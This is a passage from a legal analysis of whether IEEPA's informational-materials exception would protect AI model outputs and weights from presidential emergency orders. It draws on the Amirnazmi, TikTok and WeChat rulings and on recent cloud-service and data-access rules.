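On June 4, 2008, the day after customs officers questioned him for the second time that year, Amirnazmi called OFAC's hotline. He asked whether the exception would cover putting public documents on a website, but did not explain how ChemPlan worked or mention his Iranian customers. The Justice Department's *Indictment* followed in July, and prosecutors added bank fraud charges in October. The jury convicted him on ten of thirteen counts: four under IEEPA, three of lying to government officials and three of bank fraud. It acquitted him of one other IEEPA charge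 and two of acting as an illegal agent of a foreign government. The trial judge sentenced him to four years in prison and five years of supervised release.

### The defense and the ruling

Amirnazmi argued that ChemPlan conveyed prices and scientific information, so the exception protected his sales of it. If he was right, two of the four IEEPA convictions would have to be overturned. He also argued that OFAC's "fully created" rule contradicted the statute and was too vague to support a criminal charge. He did not claim that the First Amendment protected the sales.

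At trial, both sides had agreed to let the jury decide whether the exception applied, and the government had to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that it did not. The jurors gave no reasons, so they might have thought either that ChemPlan was not informational material or that it was informational material made to order. Scirica assumed without deciding that software could qualify as informational material, and upheld the verdict on the second ground.

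He found enough evidence for it. A computer technician who worked for TranTech testified that each ChemPlan package was "specifically tailored to the end user". Amirnazmi had promoted the software as dynamic and offered to adapt it for the petrochemical company. The trial judge had also relied on users' ability to enter their own data to generate customized reports.

Scirica judged OFAC's rule under *Chevron*, a 1984 Supreme Court decision that required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. He found the rule a permissible reading and "worthy of deference". OFAC could not restrict the sale of mass-produced informational materials, he wrote, but it could restrict materials made to a particular purchaser's specifications. He thought this a sensible way to let information circulate without letting Americans do custom work for hostile governments.

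Scirica also relied on what Congress did in 1994. Legislators presumably knew about the "fully created" rule, but they changed a different part of OFAC's interpretation and left this one alone. The committee report on the 1994 law partly supports him, since it said the amendment addressed only "some" of the Treasury's restrictive readings. But it also said the Treasury had read the 1988 law in ways Congress never intended, so leaving the rule alone did not necessarily mean that Congress approved of it.

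On vagueness, Scirica noted that businesses could ask OFAC for guidance and that IEEPA punishes only willful violations. Amirnazmi had asked but left out the facts OFAC needed to answer him.

Another part of the opinion is less helpful to a president who wants to control AI models. Amirnazmi objected that Congress had never held the meetings required every six months to consider ending the Iran emergency. Scirica answered that Congress had shown its support in other ways, including by writing the Iran sanctions into law in 2006 and again in 2010. He added that it was easy to imagine an emergency with less evidence of congressional support. A newly declared emergency over AI models would have less evidence of that support, at least at first.

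### After Loper Bright

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may still give weight to an agency's view. The Court said it was not reopening earlier decisions that had relied on *Chevron* to uphold particular agency actions, so *Amirnazmi* still binds federal trial judges in the Third Circuit. Judges elsewhere were never bound by it and now have less reason to follow it. A court in California, where Anthropic is based, could interpret the exception for itself.

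The government would still have good arguments for OFAC's rule. *Loper Bright* allows courts to respect an interpretation that an agency adopted early and held consistently, and OFAC adopted its rule within six months of the Berman Amendment and has kept it since. Congress also authorized the president, in the U.S. Code's *Authority to issue regulations* section, to issue "regulations prescribing definitions". Under *Loper Bright*, when Congress gives an agency the power to define a term, a court mainly asks whether the agency stayed within that power.

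But that section covers definitions needed to exercise the president's powers under IEEPA, and the exception describes something outside those powers. If OFAC could define the exception as narrowly as it liked, the exception would not really limit the president's power.

The statute's examples also count against OFAC's rule that exempt material must already exist at the time of the transaction. Congress added news wire feeds to the list of exempt materials in 1994, and a newspaper that subscribes to a wire pays for stories nobody has written yet. OFAC's rule allows prepaid magazine subscriptions, but its text has no similar allowance for wires. A court could resolve the conflict by adopting Scirica's distinction between standard and custom material without requiring that the material already exist. A wire service would pass that test because it sends the same story to all its subscribers,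 while a report commissioned by one customer would not.

### Outputs written on request

Suppose the president used IEEPA to stop an American lab from serving customers in Canada, with an OFAC rule like the one for Iran. The developer in Toronto subscribes to the lab's model and later asks it for a program to sort invoices. The program did not exist when the developer subscribed, and the model wrote it to the developer's specifications, so under Scirica's reasoning the exception would not protect it.

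The lab could reply that the relevant transaction is sending each answer, and that the answer already exists by then. This argument is stronger if the lab sends the whole answer at once than if it sends each word as the model produces it. But OFAC's rule also covers services that "create, or assist in the creation of" informational materials, which fairly describes what the lab sells.

Some uses of a model would have a better claim to the exemption. Scirica pointed to OFAC's *Guidance on Informational Materials* of February 2003, in which the agency allowed a database to include a function that only searched and sorted exempt information. A model that finds a published article and returns the relevant passage does something similar. Writing a new analysis of the article goes further, and in a December 2003 ruling OFAC distinguished spreading information "in-being" from providing services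 beyond that.

Editing falls in between. In September 2003 OFAC wrote that correcting the grammar of an Iranian manuscript, or reordering its sentences, might alter it enough to lose the exception. After meeting with publishers, it decided in April 2004 that ordinary copy editing was exempt. A lab could cite that ruling if a writer in Tehran asked its model to proofread a finished essay, but not if the writer asked the model to write the essay.

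The distinction can produce odd results. A lab could have its model write 10,000 articles on common programming problems and sell access to the collection, and each article would exist before anyone bought it. If the model instead wrote one of those articles, word for word, at a customer's request, the article would be made to order. A rule intended to keep Americans from doing custom work for an embargoed government is a poor fit for custom work that consists of ordinary prose and costs a few cents.

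Even if the exception did not apply, the government would find it harder to meet IEEPA's other conditions for an ordinary customer in Toronto than for Amirnazmi's customer, a state-owned company from a country already subject to a declared emergency.

### Weights that exist before the sale

Model weights satisfy the "fully created" rule more easily. Training fixes them before the lab copies them to the Toronto server, and the lab can give every buyer the same file. A version the lab fine-tuned for one foreign customer would be more like the tailored ChemPlan packages.

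The government might argue that even standard weights are never fully created, because the model produces something different for each user. The trial judge's remarks about ChemPlan's customized reports give this argument some support. But that reasoning would deny the exception to any interactive program, including a spreadsheet program sold unchanged to millions of people. The seller's tailoring of the product before the sale is a better reason to deny the exception than what a user does with it afterward.

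The harder question for weights is whether they are "information or informational materials" at all, which Scirica left open. A file of numbers learned from text is information in the ordinary sense, and the statute covers "any" information in any format. CD ROMs, which Congress listed in 1994, often carried software. But most of the listed items are things people read, watch or listen to, whereas people use weights to run a machine. Scirica noted that OFAC has consistently treated software as different from other informational materials, and its Iran rules specifically leave out exports of software subject to the EAR. A separate Justice Department rule limits the term to "expressive material" (eCFR, *Information or informational materials*).

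The government has the better argument about weights that a company keeps secret, since the company is selling a working tool and does not publish the file's contents. Open weights are a closer case because of how OFAC treats public software.

### A limit that refers to a repealed law

Even genuine information can fall outside the exception in section 1702(b)(3). The exception does not protect exports that "are otherwise controlled for export" under section 5 of the Export Administration Act, which dealt with national security. It also does not protect exports controlled under section 6, which dealt with foreign policy, if the control promotes nonproliferation or antiterrorism. Exports that would violate the espionage laws are excluded too. Without the exclusion for controlled exports, someone could send the blueprints for a controlled machine to Iran and call them informational material.

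Congress repealed sections 5 and 6 in August 2018, when it passed ECRA, but IEEPA still refers to them, as the notes in the U.S. Code confirm. OFAC hasn't updated its Iran rules either. In the eCFR, the limit in those rules still covers items that "thereafter become" controlled under the old act, although no more items can become controlled under it.

Read literally, this part of the limit no longer excludes anything, because nothing "is" controlled under a repealed section. That reading would help a developer resisting an AI order, but a court would probably look for another. ECRA forbids Commerce to control items that IEEPA's exceptions protect. If those exceptions now covered all information, Commerce would lose control of blueprints and technical data, which Congress told it to control in the same 2018 law.

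The government would prefer to treat the old references as references to ECRA. That would preserve controls on technical data, but it would also make the protection in ECRA circular. ECRA bars Commerce from controlling information that the exception protects, but under this reading the exception would not cover anything Commerce controls for these purposes, so the agency could remove almost any information from the exception by controlling it. Patel allowed the government to do something similar with encryption in 1997, but the export statute did not yet contain ECRA's bar.

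Under a third reading, an item's status depends on whether the old act would have covered it. OFAC's Cuba rules, as CustomsMobile reproduces them, take this approach by excluding anything that "would be controlled" under the act's 1993 text, including software that is not publicly available. This seems the most workable reading, because it keeps traditional technical data controlled and prevents Commerce from narrowing the exception at will. Courts would still have to decide whether the 1993 text covers only the items controlled that year or everything the act allowed the government to control.

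Under the Cuba wording, the exception would not cover a lab's secret weights if they count as software. Another OFAC definition, *OFAC 31 CFR 536.306*, also excludes software that is not publicly available. Neither provision expressly exempts public software, but both leave room to argue that it qualifies. An online commentary, *BIS Advisory Opinion (Cloud based Storefronts)*, suggests that OFAC may be presumed to share BIS's interpretations where OFAC's definition depends on the export rules. BIS treats open-weight models as published, so a developer who posts weights for anyone to download has a better claim to the exception than one who sells them privately.

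An ordinary answer, such as a cover letter, would not fall under this limit on the Cuba approach. A detailed design for controlled spyware probably would, if the old act allowed the government to control that technology. The "fully created" rule is therefore the more serious obstacle for most outputs.

### The government's description in the Maine case

The government has recently described the exception more broadly while defending sanctions over the International Criminal Court (ICC), which prosecutes war crimes and genocide. President Trump imposed these sanctions under IEEPA in February 2025. They prohibit Americans from providing services to the court's prosecutor and other sanctioned people.

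Two human rights advocates, Matthew Smith and Akila Radhakrishnan, sued in federal court in Maine so they could keep giving the prosecutor's office evidence and legal advice. Their *Amended Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025), filed by the American Civil Liberties Union, argues that the order violates the First Amendment and IEEPA's exception for informational materials.

The Justice Department answered that the advocates had little to fear. Shumate, Haas, Elliott and colleagues (2025), in *Defendants’ Reply in Support of Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss*, called the exception an "explicit statutory provision" that the sanctions rules respected. They cited OFAC guidance that Americans do not violate sanctions through constitutionally protected speech, and suggested that the advocates ask OFAC for advice or a license. The brief did not mention the "fully created" rule, although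 legal advice written for the prosecutor would seem to be made to order.

The government's lawyers narrowed this assurance in a footnote. They said the order does not prohibit "pure independent speech", but they distinguished such speech from activities that could count as services mainly benefiting a sanctioned person. This resembles Scirica's distinction, with more emphasis on whom the work is for. On this view, an article that an AI company publishes would be independent speech, but the same text sold to a sanctioned customer as an answer could be a service.

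The court denied the motion to dismiss on September 28, 2026, and the government answered the complaint on October 13, according to the ACLU's *Smith v. Trump* case page. Other judges have ruled against the ICC sanctions. The Open Society Justice Initiative's *U.S. Court Bars Enforcement of Sanctions that Undermine the Rule of Law* (2026) reports that in February a New York judge permanently protected two law professors from the sanctions on First Amendment grounds.

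In May a judge in Washington blocked enforcement of sanctions against Francesca Albanese, a United Nations expert whom the government had sanctioned after she urged the International Criminal Court to pursue Israeli officials and American companies. The ACLU's *Plaintiffs’ Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2026) reproduces the opinion, which the government has appealed. The judge reasoned that the sanctions order restricts speech according to its content, because it applies only to speech that benefits a sanctioned person. If that reasoning survives the appeal, the government could not avoid the First Amendment just by calling a made-to-order answer a service, at least where an American speaker's rights were at stake.

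## The 2020 orders against TikTok and WeChat

In August 2020, President Trump tried to use IEEPA to ban two Chinese-owned apps, TikTok and WeChat, from the United States. Judges blocked both bans before the end of the year. In the TikTok cases, the judges relied on the exception for informational materials, which had not protected Amirnazmi. An app that carries words and pictures to millions of people is more like a chatbot than ChemPlan was, so a lab fighting an emergency order would probably cite these rulings first.

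### The orders and Commerce's lists

Trump based both orders on an emergency he had declared in May 2019 over foreign adversaries' ability to exploit American communications technology. Executive Order 13942 dealt with TikTok, a video-sharing app that belonged to ByteDance of Beijing and had more than 100 million American users. Executive Order 13943 dealt with WeChat, Tencent's app for messages, calls, social media and payments, which had about 19 million regular users in the United States. Trump said of both apps that the Chinese Communist Party might obtain the data they collected and might use the apps to censor posts or spread disinformation.

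Trump left it to Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross to decide which transactions to ban, and Ross published a list for each app on September 18. The TikTok list, which the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (2020) reproduces, barred companies from:

- distributing the app or its updates through an app store
- hosting it on their servers
- providing content delivery networks, which speed up an app by storing copies of its content near its users
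- contracting to carry its internet traffic
- using its code or functions in other software

The WeChat list contained similar bans, plus one on payments through the app and one on anything Ross might add later. The WeChat bans were to begin on September 20. For TikTok, the app-store ban was to begin on September 27 and the other four on November 12.

Both of Ross's lists applied only to "business-to-business transactions" and did not forbid anyone to use either app. The TikTok list also exempted whatever users sent one another. But an app that no American company will host or update soon stops working, and Ross said publicly that WeChat would be shut down "for all practical purposes".

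### Four injunctions

The four rulings that followed were preliminary injunctions, which stop the government from acting while a lawsuit continues. To get one, a plaintiff usually has to show that it is likely to win the lawsuit and that waiting for the outcome would do it lasting harm.

WeChat's users won first, in a suit brought by a nonprofit called the U.S. WeChat Users Alliance together with individual and business users. On September 19, in *U.S. WeChat Users Alliance v. Trump* (2020), Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California blocked the six specific bans nationwide. She found "serious questions" under the First Amendment, a lower standard than a likely win, because the bans seemed to restrict much more speech than national security required. Many Chinese speakers had no substitute for WeChat. One plaintiff, Elaine Peng, ran a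 mental-health charity that served more than 400 people through the app, most of them elderly, not fluent in English, or both. Beeler thought the government had shown a general threat from China but had only "modest" evidence about WeChat itself, and that it could have kept the app off government devices instead.

TikTok and ByteDance sued in Washington. On September 27, hours before the app-store ban was due to start, Judge Carl Nichols blocked it and postponed ruling on the other four bans. He found that the app-store ban probably violated IEEPA's exceptions for informational materials and personal communications.

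Three people who earned money from TikTok videos brought the next case, *Marland v. Trump* (2020), in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania. One of them, Cosette Rinab, earned $5,000 to $10,000 for each video she made for fashion brands and other companies. On October 30, Judge Wendy Beetlestone blocked all five bans nationwide, relying only on the exception for informational materials. The government wanted her to protect just the three plaintiffs, but the companies that supported TikTok had no way to keep it running only for them and their millions of followers.

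On December 7 Nichols extended his own injunction to all five bans. He again relied on both exceptions and added that Ross had probably violated the Administrative Procedure Act by ignoring an obvious alternative. Trump had separately ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American operations, but Ross's bans would have taken effect even if the sale had gone through.

An AI developer could use that last argument against an IEEPA order if, for example, Commerce shut down a model without considering whether the developer could block the dangerous answers. A developer usually could not make this argument against an order under ECRA, which exempts most export-control work from the Administrative Procedure Act. Nichols and Beetlestone both rejected the government's claim that courts could not review what Commerce did under IEEPA.

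### The meaning of "indirectly"

IEEPA bars the president from regulating the import or export of informational materials "directly or indirectly". The government argued that Ross was regulating commerce, not content. It said his lists of prohibited transactions covered contracts between companies, and that any harm to the exchange of videos was incidental.

Beetlestone answered that the bans should be judged by their effect. They would stop over 100 million Americans from exchanging videos with one another and with some 600 million users abroad, so they regulated that exchange at least indirectly. She pointed out that Congress had added the word "indirectly" in 1988 to reject the government's "incidental" argument. When the government warned that her reading would create an "IEEPA-free zone", she replied that Congress had already created one.

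In his December opinion, Nichols reasoned that nobody can regulate a thing indirectly without aiming at it, so a court must ask what the government was trying to control. He looked to Trump's order and the internal memo Ross had relied on, which both named two goals: keeping Americans' data from China and keeping Chinese propaganda out of the United States. The memo counted "text, images, video, and audio" as data, and these are informational materials. Nichols therefore concluded that Ross was using business contracts to control information.

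Nichols took this approach from *Walsh v. Brady*, a 1991 D.C. Circuit ruling about a man who wanted to travel to Cuba to buy political posters. The Treasury's travel restrictions made that difficult, but their goal was to deprive Cuba of hard currency, and the court upheld them. The court gave the Treasury's old requirement that importers pay into blocked accounts as an example of an unlawful rule.

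The two tests can give different results. Suppose the government shut down the *New York Times* for smuggling drugs with its newspapers. Nichols, who used this example, thought the shutdown might be lawful, but not if the government's aim was to stop Russian propaganda. Under Beetlestone's test, the drug-smuggling shutdown is harder to defend as lawful, because it would stop the news whatever the government's aim. She accepted that a "tangential" effect would not count, but did not say where that category ends. The weakness of Nichols's test is that officials can avoid the exception by being careful about what they write down.

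On appeal, the government said Nichols had misunderstood its aim. According to Jeydel and Egan (2021), *An “IEEPA-Free Zone” for TikTok and other Chinese Mobile Applications?*, the government argued in its brief that the bans targeted metadata, such as users' locations and browsing histories, and that people could post the same videos elsewhere. The metadata argument would matter under Nichols's test, but it does not explain the pages of Ross's memo about propaganda.

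An emergency order on AI could take the same form as Ross's lists. For example, the president could declare an emergency over AI-assisted hacking and bar American cloud companies from running a lab's model for foreign customers. The order would name only business contracts, but foreigners would stop receiving the model's answers. If those answers are informational materials, Beetlestone's test would probably protect them. Under Nichols's test, the result would depend on the government's reasons. An order meant to keep foreigners from learning about software flaws would be aimed at information. If the order was meant to deny a foreign army a hacking tool, the government could call the loss of harmless answers, such as cover letters and recipes, incidental. Drafters could follow President Clinton's encryption order, which gave software's "functional capacity" as the reason for controlling it.

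In 2020 the government also cited Congress's 2014 amendment to IEEPA, which let the president block the property of people who commit economic espionage in cyberspace. The government argued that this showed Congress wanted presidents to be able to regulate internet companies. Nichols agreed that curbing cyber espionage was a legitimate goal, but held that an order with that goal could still violate the exception.

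### Personal communications of no value

IEEPA has contained a separate exception for personal communications since 1977. It protects mail, telegrams, phone calls and any "other personal communication", provided that they don't transfer anything of value. A letter with a check in it, for example, does not qualify.

Many TikTok videos, comments and private messages are personal in this sense. The government argued that they still involved something of value, because TikTok profits from what its users post. Nichols held that the value has to pass between the people communicating. Telephone companies and postal services also profit from carrying messages, so under the government's reading the exception would protect almost nothing.

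The government replied on appeal that a telephone company earns money by transmitting calls, whereas TikTok earns it from the content of the communications it carries. In *TikTok v. Trump and the Uncertain Future of National Security-Based Restrictions*, Horowitz and Check also call Nichols's reasoning unstable, since personal data plainly has commercial and intelligence value. The data does have that value, but this doesn't answer his point about the statute's wording, because Congress protected telephone calls by name even though a phone company's call records are valuable too.

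Beeler was less receptive to this exception. The WeChat users argued that the bans prohibited personal communication, but she could not conclude on the record that they were likely to win on that point.

The exception would be of little use to an AI lab. When a developer in Toronto pays for a model's answers, money passes between the two parties, so Nichols's reading favors the government. A free account avoids that problem, but the answer may still be worth something, particularly if it is a working program. It is also doubtful that an answer a company's software writes for a stranger is a "personal" communication. The exception fits better when people use a model to talk to each other, as when it translates messages between a grandmother in Montreal and her family in Ohio.

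### From a video platform to a model

TikTok mostly passed on videos that its users made, and Nichols called the app "primarily a conduit" in his September opinion. An AI lab, by contrast, sells answers that its own model generates. The sale should not matter, because the exception covers informational materials "whether commercial or otherwise", and Nichols used that phrase to reject the argument about business transactions. Producing the material shouldn't matter either, since newspapers and news wires sell what they produce.

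A bigger difference is that a model's outputs have no human author. The exception mentions "any information" without saying who must have created it, and no judge in 2020 had to decide whether it covers machine-written text. The government did not dispute that TikTok's videos were informational materials, but it would surely dispute that a model's answers are, especially code that breaks into a server.

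The government also cited *Amirnazmi* and OFAC's "fully created" rule, arguing that most TikTok videos did not exist before their makers opened the app. In September, Nichols replied that users could film a video on their phones and post it later. In December, he held that the rule exceeded the statute because it would allow a ban on related services, such as marketing, even when the government's real aim was to control information. The December ruling gives a lab outside the Third Circuit a useful precedent against the rule.

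Beetlestone, whose court is in the Third Circuit, had to follow *Amirnazmi*, which she interpreted in light of why Congress protects information. In her reading, the government may regulate the sale of a custom product to one buyer because it has little effect on the wider exchange of information, but mass-produced material for a large audience is protected. She concluded that a ban on a platform with 700 million users fell within the exception.

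This reasoning is harder to apply to a chatbot, because each answer is custom-made for one reader and so falls on the unprotected side of her distinction. A lab could reply that she looked at the effect of the whole ban, and that cutting off millions of foreign users would also greatly harm the exchange of information. But each video she was protecting went out to a wide audience, whereas a chatbot's answers are custom-made no matter how many people use it. The government would probably win this point in the Third Circuit.

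The direction of the traffic also matters, because the exception's limit for material "otherwise controlled for export" applies only to exports, while the exception itself protects both imports and exports. TikTok carried videos both ways, and the company said American material made up as much as 60 percent of what people watched in some foreign markets. When an American lab serves foreign customers, prompts come in and answers go out. The government did not rely on the export limit against TikTok, but it would be an obvious argument against a model that can write attack code.

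Trump's 2020 orders also regulated dealings with two foreign companies, ByteDance and Tencent, so the judges did not have to decide whether the property at stake involved the foreign interest that § 1702 requires. If an order targeted an American lab, the government would have to identify such an interest before the exceptions became relevant.

Beeler's First Amendment reasoning would help an AI company less than it helped WeChat's users. She relied on the lack of any substitute for WeChat, but people who lose one AI model can usually switch to another. An order limited to foreigners would also not affect most American users, unless the company had to shut the model down for everyone, as Anthropic did in June 2026.

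The courts' reading of "indirectly" is the part of the TikTok rulings that best applies to AI models. If a model's answers are informational materials, the president cannot avoid the exception by regulating the lab's cloud provider, app store or payment processor instead.

### Revocation and the 2024 statute

No appeals court reviewed these rulings. President Biden revoked both orders in June 2021, and the parties agreed to dismiss the appeals, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Restricting TikTok (Part I)* (2023). Biden left the 2019 emergency and the order to sell TikTok in place. The rulings are therefore early decisions by trial judges, and other courts do not have to follow them. Beetlestone, for instance, required the plaintiffs to show only a "reasonable probability" of winning, which in her circuit can be less than an even chance.

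After the rulings, Congress considered TikTok bills in 2023, many of which would have removed IEEPA's exceptions, as the Congressional Research Service noted that September. In April 2024 it instead passed a separate law, the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act, which covered much the same services that Ross had tried to ban. The act made it unlawful for American companies to help distribute, maintain or update TikTok after January 19, 2025, unless the app's American operations were free of Chinese control.

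TikTok and a group of its users challenged the law under the First Amendment, but the Supreme Court upheld it as applied to them in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland*, decided on January 17, 2025. The vote was 9–0, with separate opinions by Justices Sotomayor and Gorsuch, according to SCOTUSblog's *TikTok, Inc. v. Garland*. The Federalist Society explains that the Court applied intermediate scrutiny because it thought the law was aimed at China's access to the data of 170 million Americans, not at what people said on the app. Trump then suspended enforcement, and TikTok's American business eventually went to a joint venture with majority-American ownership, according to Wang and Lee's *The Exception That Persists* (2026).

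*Garland* does not undermine the 2020 rulings. IEEPA's exceptions limit only the power that Congress delegated to the president, so they do not apply to a law that Congress passes itself. The justices therefore had no reason to interpret "indirectly" or "informational materials". They emphasized that "Congress has determined that divestiture is necessary", as quoted in the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows TikTok ban to go into effect* (2025). A president acting alone under IEEPA could not cite such a determination.

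The government could still cite *Garland* if a lab challenged an AI order under the First Amendment, since the case shows that a ban on a service full of speech can survive when the government's reason is unrelated to what people say. But that case concerned a foreign owner's access to Americans' data. If the government is worried that foreigners will learn how to break into computers from an American company's model, its reason for the order is the content of the model's answers.

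## Emergency orders on cloud services and data

The TikTok orders tried to keep foreign apps out of the United States, whereas an emergency order on an AI model would restrict what an American company provides to foreigners. The government has also used IEEPA to control what Americans provide to foreigners. The Treasury has banned some cloud services to Russia, Commerce has proposed requiring cloud companies to identify their foreign customers, and the Justice Department has restricted foreign access to Americans' personal data. These three actions are the best evidence that IEEPA can cover remote access, although they all rest on the executive branch's own reading of the statute.

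### Cloud services to Russia

In April 2021 President Biden declared an emergency over Russia's harmful activities abroad, including cyberattacks and election interference. A year later, after Russia invaded Ukraine, he issued Executive Order 14071 under that emergency. According to OFAC's *Publication of Russian Harmful Foreign Activities Sanctions Regulations Determination* (2024), the order lets the Treasury prohibit Americans from supplying "any category of services" to anyone located in Russia.

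The Treasury used this power on June 12, 2024. OFAC's *Prohibition on Certain Information Technology and Software Services* (2024) bans IT consultancy and design services to people in Russia. It also bans IT support and "cloud-based services" for software used in business management or in design and manufacturing. From September 12, 2024, an American company could no longer let an engineer in Moscow use its design program through a web browser, even if the program stayed on a server in Virginia.

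In its cloud opinions, BIS says the same transaction is not an export of software. OFAC did not have to disagree, because Biden's order covers supplying a service, whether or not any software is transferred.

The ban has exceptions. Americans may still serve companies in Russia that Americans own or control, and may help businesses without Russian owners close or sell their operations there. They may also provide services for any program that Commerce would let them export to Russia. OFAC therefore used Commerce's rules to decide which programs were sensitive, and restricted both copies and remote use of those programs.

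Along with the ban, OFAC (2024) issued general licenses, which allow whole classes of transactions without an application. One covers medicine and food, and another telecommunications and some internet communications. *OFAC FAQ 1184*, a copy of the agency's guidance with a commentary, notes that OFAC did not aim to prohibit all IT services to Russia. The law firm Orrick (2024) says Americans may serve a Russian-owned company in a third country if the services are not passed on to people in Russia. The Harvard Law Review essay, written after the June 2026 order to Anthropic, treats the ban as still in force.

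The second part of the ban covers business-management and design software, so it would apply to a model built into a cloud design program but not to most conversations with a general chatbot. A model that writes custom software for a firm in Moscow might also be providing IT design services, although OFAC evidently wrote that category for human consultants.

### Identity checks for foreign cloud customers

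The cloud proposal rests on an older emergency, which President Obama declared over malicious cyber activity in Executive Order 13694 of April 2015. President Trump took further action under that emergency in Executive Order 13984 of January 19, 2021, as Hayes, Tremaine and colleagues explain in *US Infrastructure as a Service Providers (IaaS)* (2021). Foreign hackers were renting American servers to attack American targets, then moving to new servers before investigators could catch up.

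Three years later, the Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) proposed rules to carry out that order. The rules would require American companies that rent out computing capacity to verify their foreign customers' identities, keep records, and ensure that foreign resellers did the same. Companies with good programs for preventing abuse could apply for an exemption from the identity checks.

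Commerce could also prohibit or limit accounts, but only after an investigation. It would have to find either that a particular foreign person had a pattern of using or supplying American cloud services for cyberattacks, or that a significant number of people in a foreign country were doing so.

Another part of the proposal, based on Biden's 2023 order on AI, would have required cloud companies to identify any foreign customer training a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks, and to report the training run. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the basis for this part but left his own 2021 order in place. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the proposal as not yet final in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*.

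The proposal would cover few ordinary users of AI models. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, the proposal applies to services on which customers can run software "that is not predefined". Someone who types a question into a chatbot is using the company's own model, which is predefined software. It is less clear whether the proposal would cover a service that also runs the customer's own programs on the provider's servers, as some AI coding tools do.

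Identity checks would still have been useful in June 2026, when Anthropic could not tell its foreign users from its American ones. Companies that commented on an earlier version of the cloud rules told Commerce that providers normally asked new customers for only an email address and a payment method. IEEPA gives the president a separate power to demand records and reports about the transactions it covers, so an order requiring AI companies to identify foreign customers would be easier to defend than one requiring them to stop serving those customers.

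### Access to Americans' data

The Department of Justice's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025) is the most developed of the three measures. It relies on the 2019 emergency over communications technology, which Trump also used against TikTok. In February 2024, Biden expanded that emergency in Executive Order 14117 to cover attempts by certain countries to obtain and exploit Americans' sensitive data. The countries are China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. The rule took effect on April 8, 2025, and was still in the federal regulations in June 2026, according to the eCFR.

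The rule prohibits American companies from selling large sets of sensitive data to those countries or to "covered persons", such as companies those countries control. The size threshold depends on the type of data. In its October 2024 proposal, the Justice Department set it at more than 100 Americans for genomes and more than 100,000 for ordinary identifiers such as phone numbers. Companies may still hire covered persons, buy services from them or accept their investments, but must meet security requirements if this would give covered persons access to such data.

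The exemptions include official US government business, ordinary financial services, telecommunications, some transactions within a corporate group, and data that regulators need to approve drugs. Personal communications and informational materials are exempt too. A company can apply for a license or ask for an advisory opinion.

The department regulated the agreements that give people access to data, so it does not have to show that anyone looked at the data. In one of its examples, a covered data scientist at a financial company has administrator rights to customers' records. The agreement is restricted because those rights would let the scientist view and download them. Under the EAR, by contrast, BIS does not treat potential access to technology as a release.

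A president could write a similar rule for model weights, restricting jobs and service contracts that give certain foreigners access to them. But it might not cover the French engineer in San Francisco, because the data rule generally treats anyone in the United States as a US person, whereas the EAR treat her as a foreign person.

### How a subscription becomes foreign property

Section 1702 covers only property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest, and the Justice Department repeated this condition in its rule. A Chinese company that wants to buy Americans' medical records has an interest in them through the deal, which would give it a right to receive them, even though it does not own them.

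OFAC uses the same reasoning for services. Its Russia regulations define property to include "services of any nature whatsoever", contracts of every kind, and future and contingent interests. They define an interest in property as an interest "of any nature whatsoever, direct or indirect". The Moscow engineer's subscription to the design program is therefore property, and the engineer has an interest in it. The American company deals in that property each time it lets the engineer use the program.

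Under definitions like these, a Canadian customer's subscription would create a sufficient interest. The statute refers to "any foreign country or a national thereof", so the customer's country does not have to be hostile. A developer in Toronto who pays $20 a month for a model has a contractual right to its answers, and therefore an interest in each answer the lab sends. That interest is more concrete than any Judge Patel identified in Bernstein's encryption program. A free account is a weaker case, though its terms of service are usually a contract too.

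Open weights are harder to fit into this scheme. *AI Foundation Models and National Security* (Massey, 2025) points out that people can use open-source software without any transaction, so controls on transactions can miss it. Before someone in Toronto downloads a free model, it is hard to identify any property of theirs that the developer is dealing in. The government would have to argue that the chance to download the file is itself an interest.

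A court might not accept OFAC's definitions as readily as it once did. The Justice Department cites several rulings that the executive branch may define IEEPA's terms, but the ACLU (2024) replies that these rulings relied on the now-overruled *Chevron*. The government can also support a broad reading with *Global Relief Foundation v. O'Neill* (2002), in which the Seventh Circuit reasoned from IEEPA's purpose that a foreigner who benefits from property can have an interest in it, even if an American charity holds the legal title.

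The government has much less precedent for cutting off customers in a friendly country. The Russia ban applies to people located in Russia. The cloud proposal would have required Canadian customers to prove their identity, but would have blocked them only after findings about them or their country. Under the data rule, Canadians who buy large sets of Americans' data must promise the seller not to pass the data on to a listed country. An AI lab could accept similar terms for its Canadian customers without losing them.

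### A model used only by Americans

The Toronto developer has an interest in their subscription, not in the model. The government could use that interest to stop the lab from answering the developer, but not to stop it from answering a customer in Ohio. If the lab blocked every foreign user, the government would need another foreign interest to regulate the remaining service.

Large AI companies often have foreign investors, and the government could try to meet the foreign-interest requirement by arguing that each investor has an indirect interest in everything the company owns, including the weights. OFAC does not usually go that far. When it freezes a sanctioned person's assets, it treats a company's property as frozen too only if sanctioned people own at least half of the company. That rule concerns sanctions, and the statute's phrase "any interest" could cover smaller stakes. But if a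 foreigner with a few shares were enough, the requirement would exclude almost nothing that large American companies do at home.

A foreign lender that held the weights as security for a loan, or a foreign partner that owned part of the model, would have a much clearer interest in them. Without a foreign interest like these, IEEPA does not authorize an order against a model that only Americans use. An order aimed at foreign users could still shut the model down for Americans in practice, as happened in June 2026.

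### Expressive and functional material

The foreign-interest requirement excludes so little when the customers are foreign that the exception for informational materials matters more. The Justice Department's data rule defines the exception narrowly, covering only "expressive material" and leaving out data that is "technical, functional, or otherwise non-expressive". In its proposal, the department described non-expressive data as data not intended to communicate any idea. The definition applies only to the data rule, but the government could copy it into an order on AI.

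The department argues that most of the statute's examples, such as films, posters and artworks, communicate ideas, and that the general words around them should have a similar meaning. Congress also titled its 1994 amendment "Free Trade in Ideas". The department adds that the TikTok rulings do not contradict this reading, because everyone in those cases agreed that the videos were informational materials.

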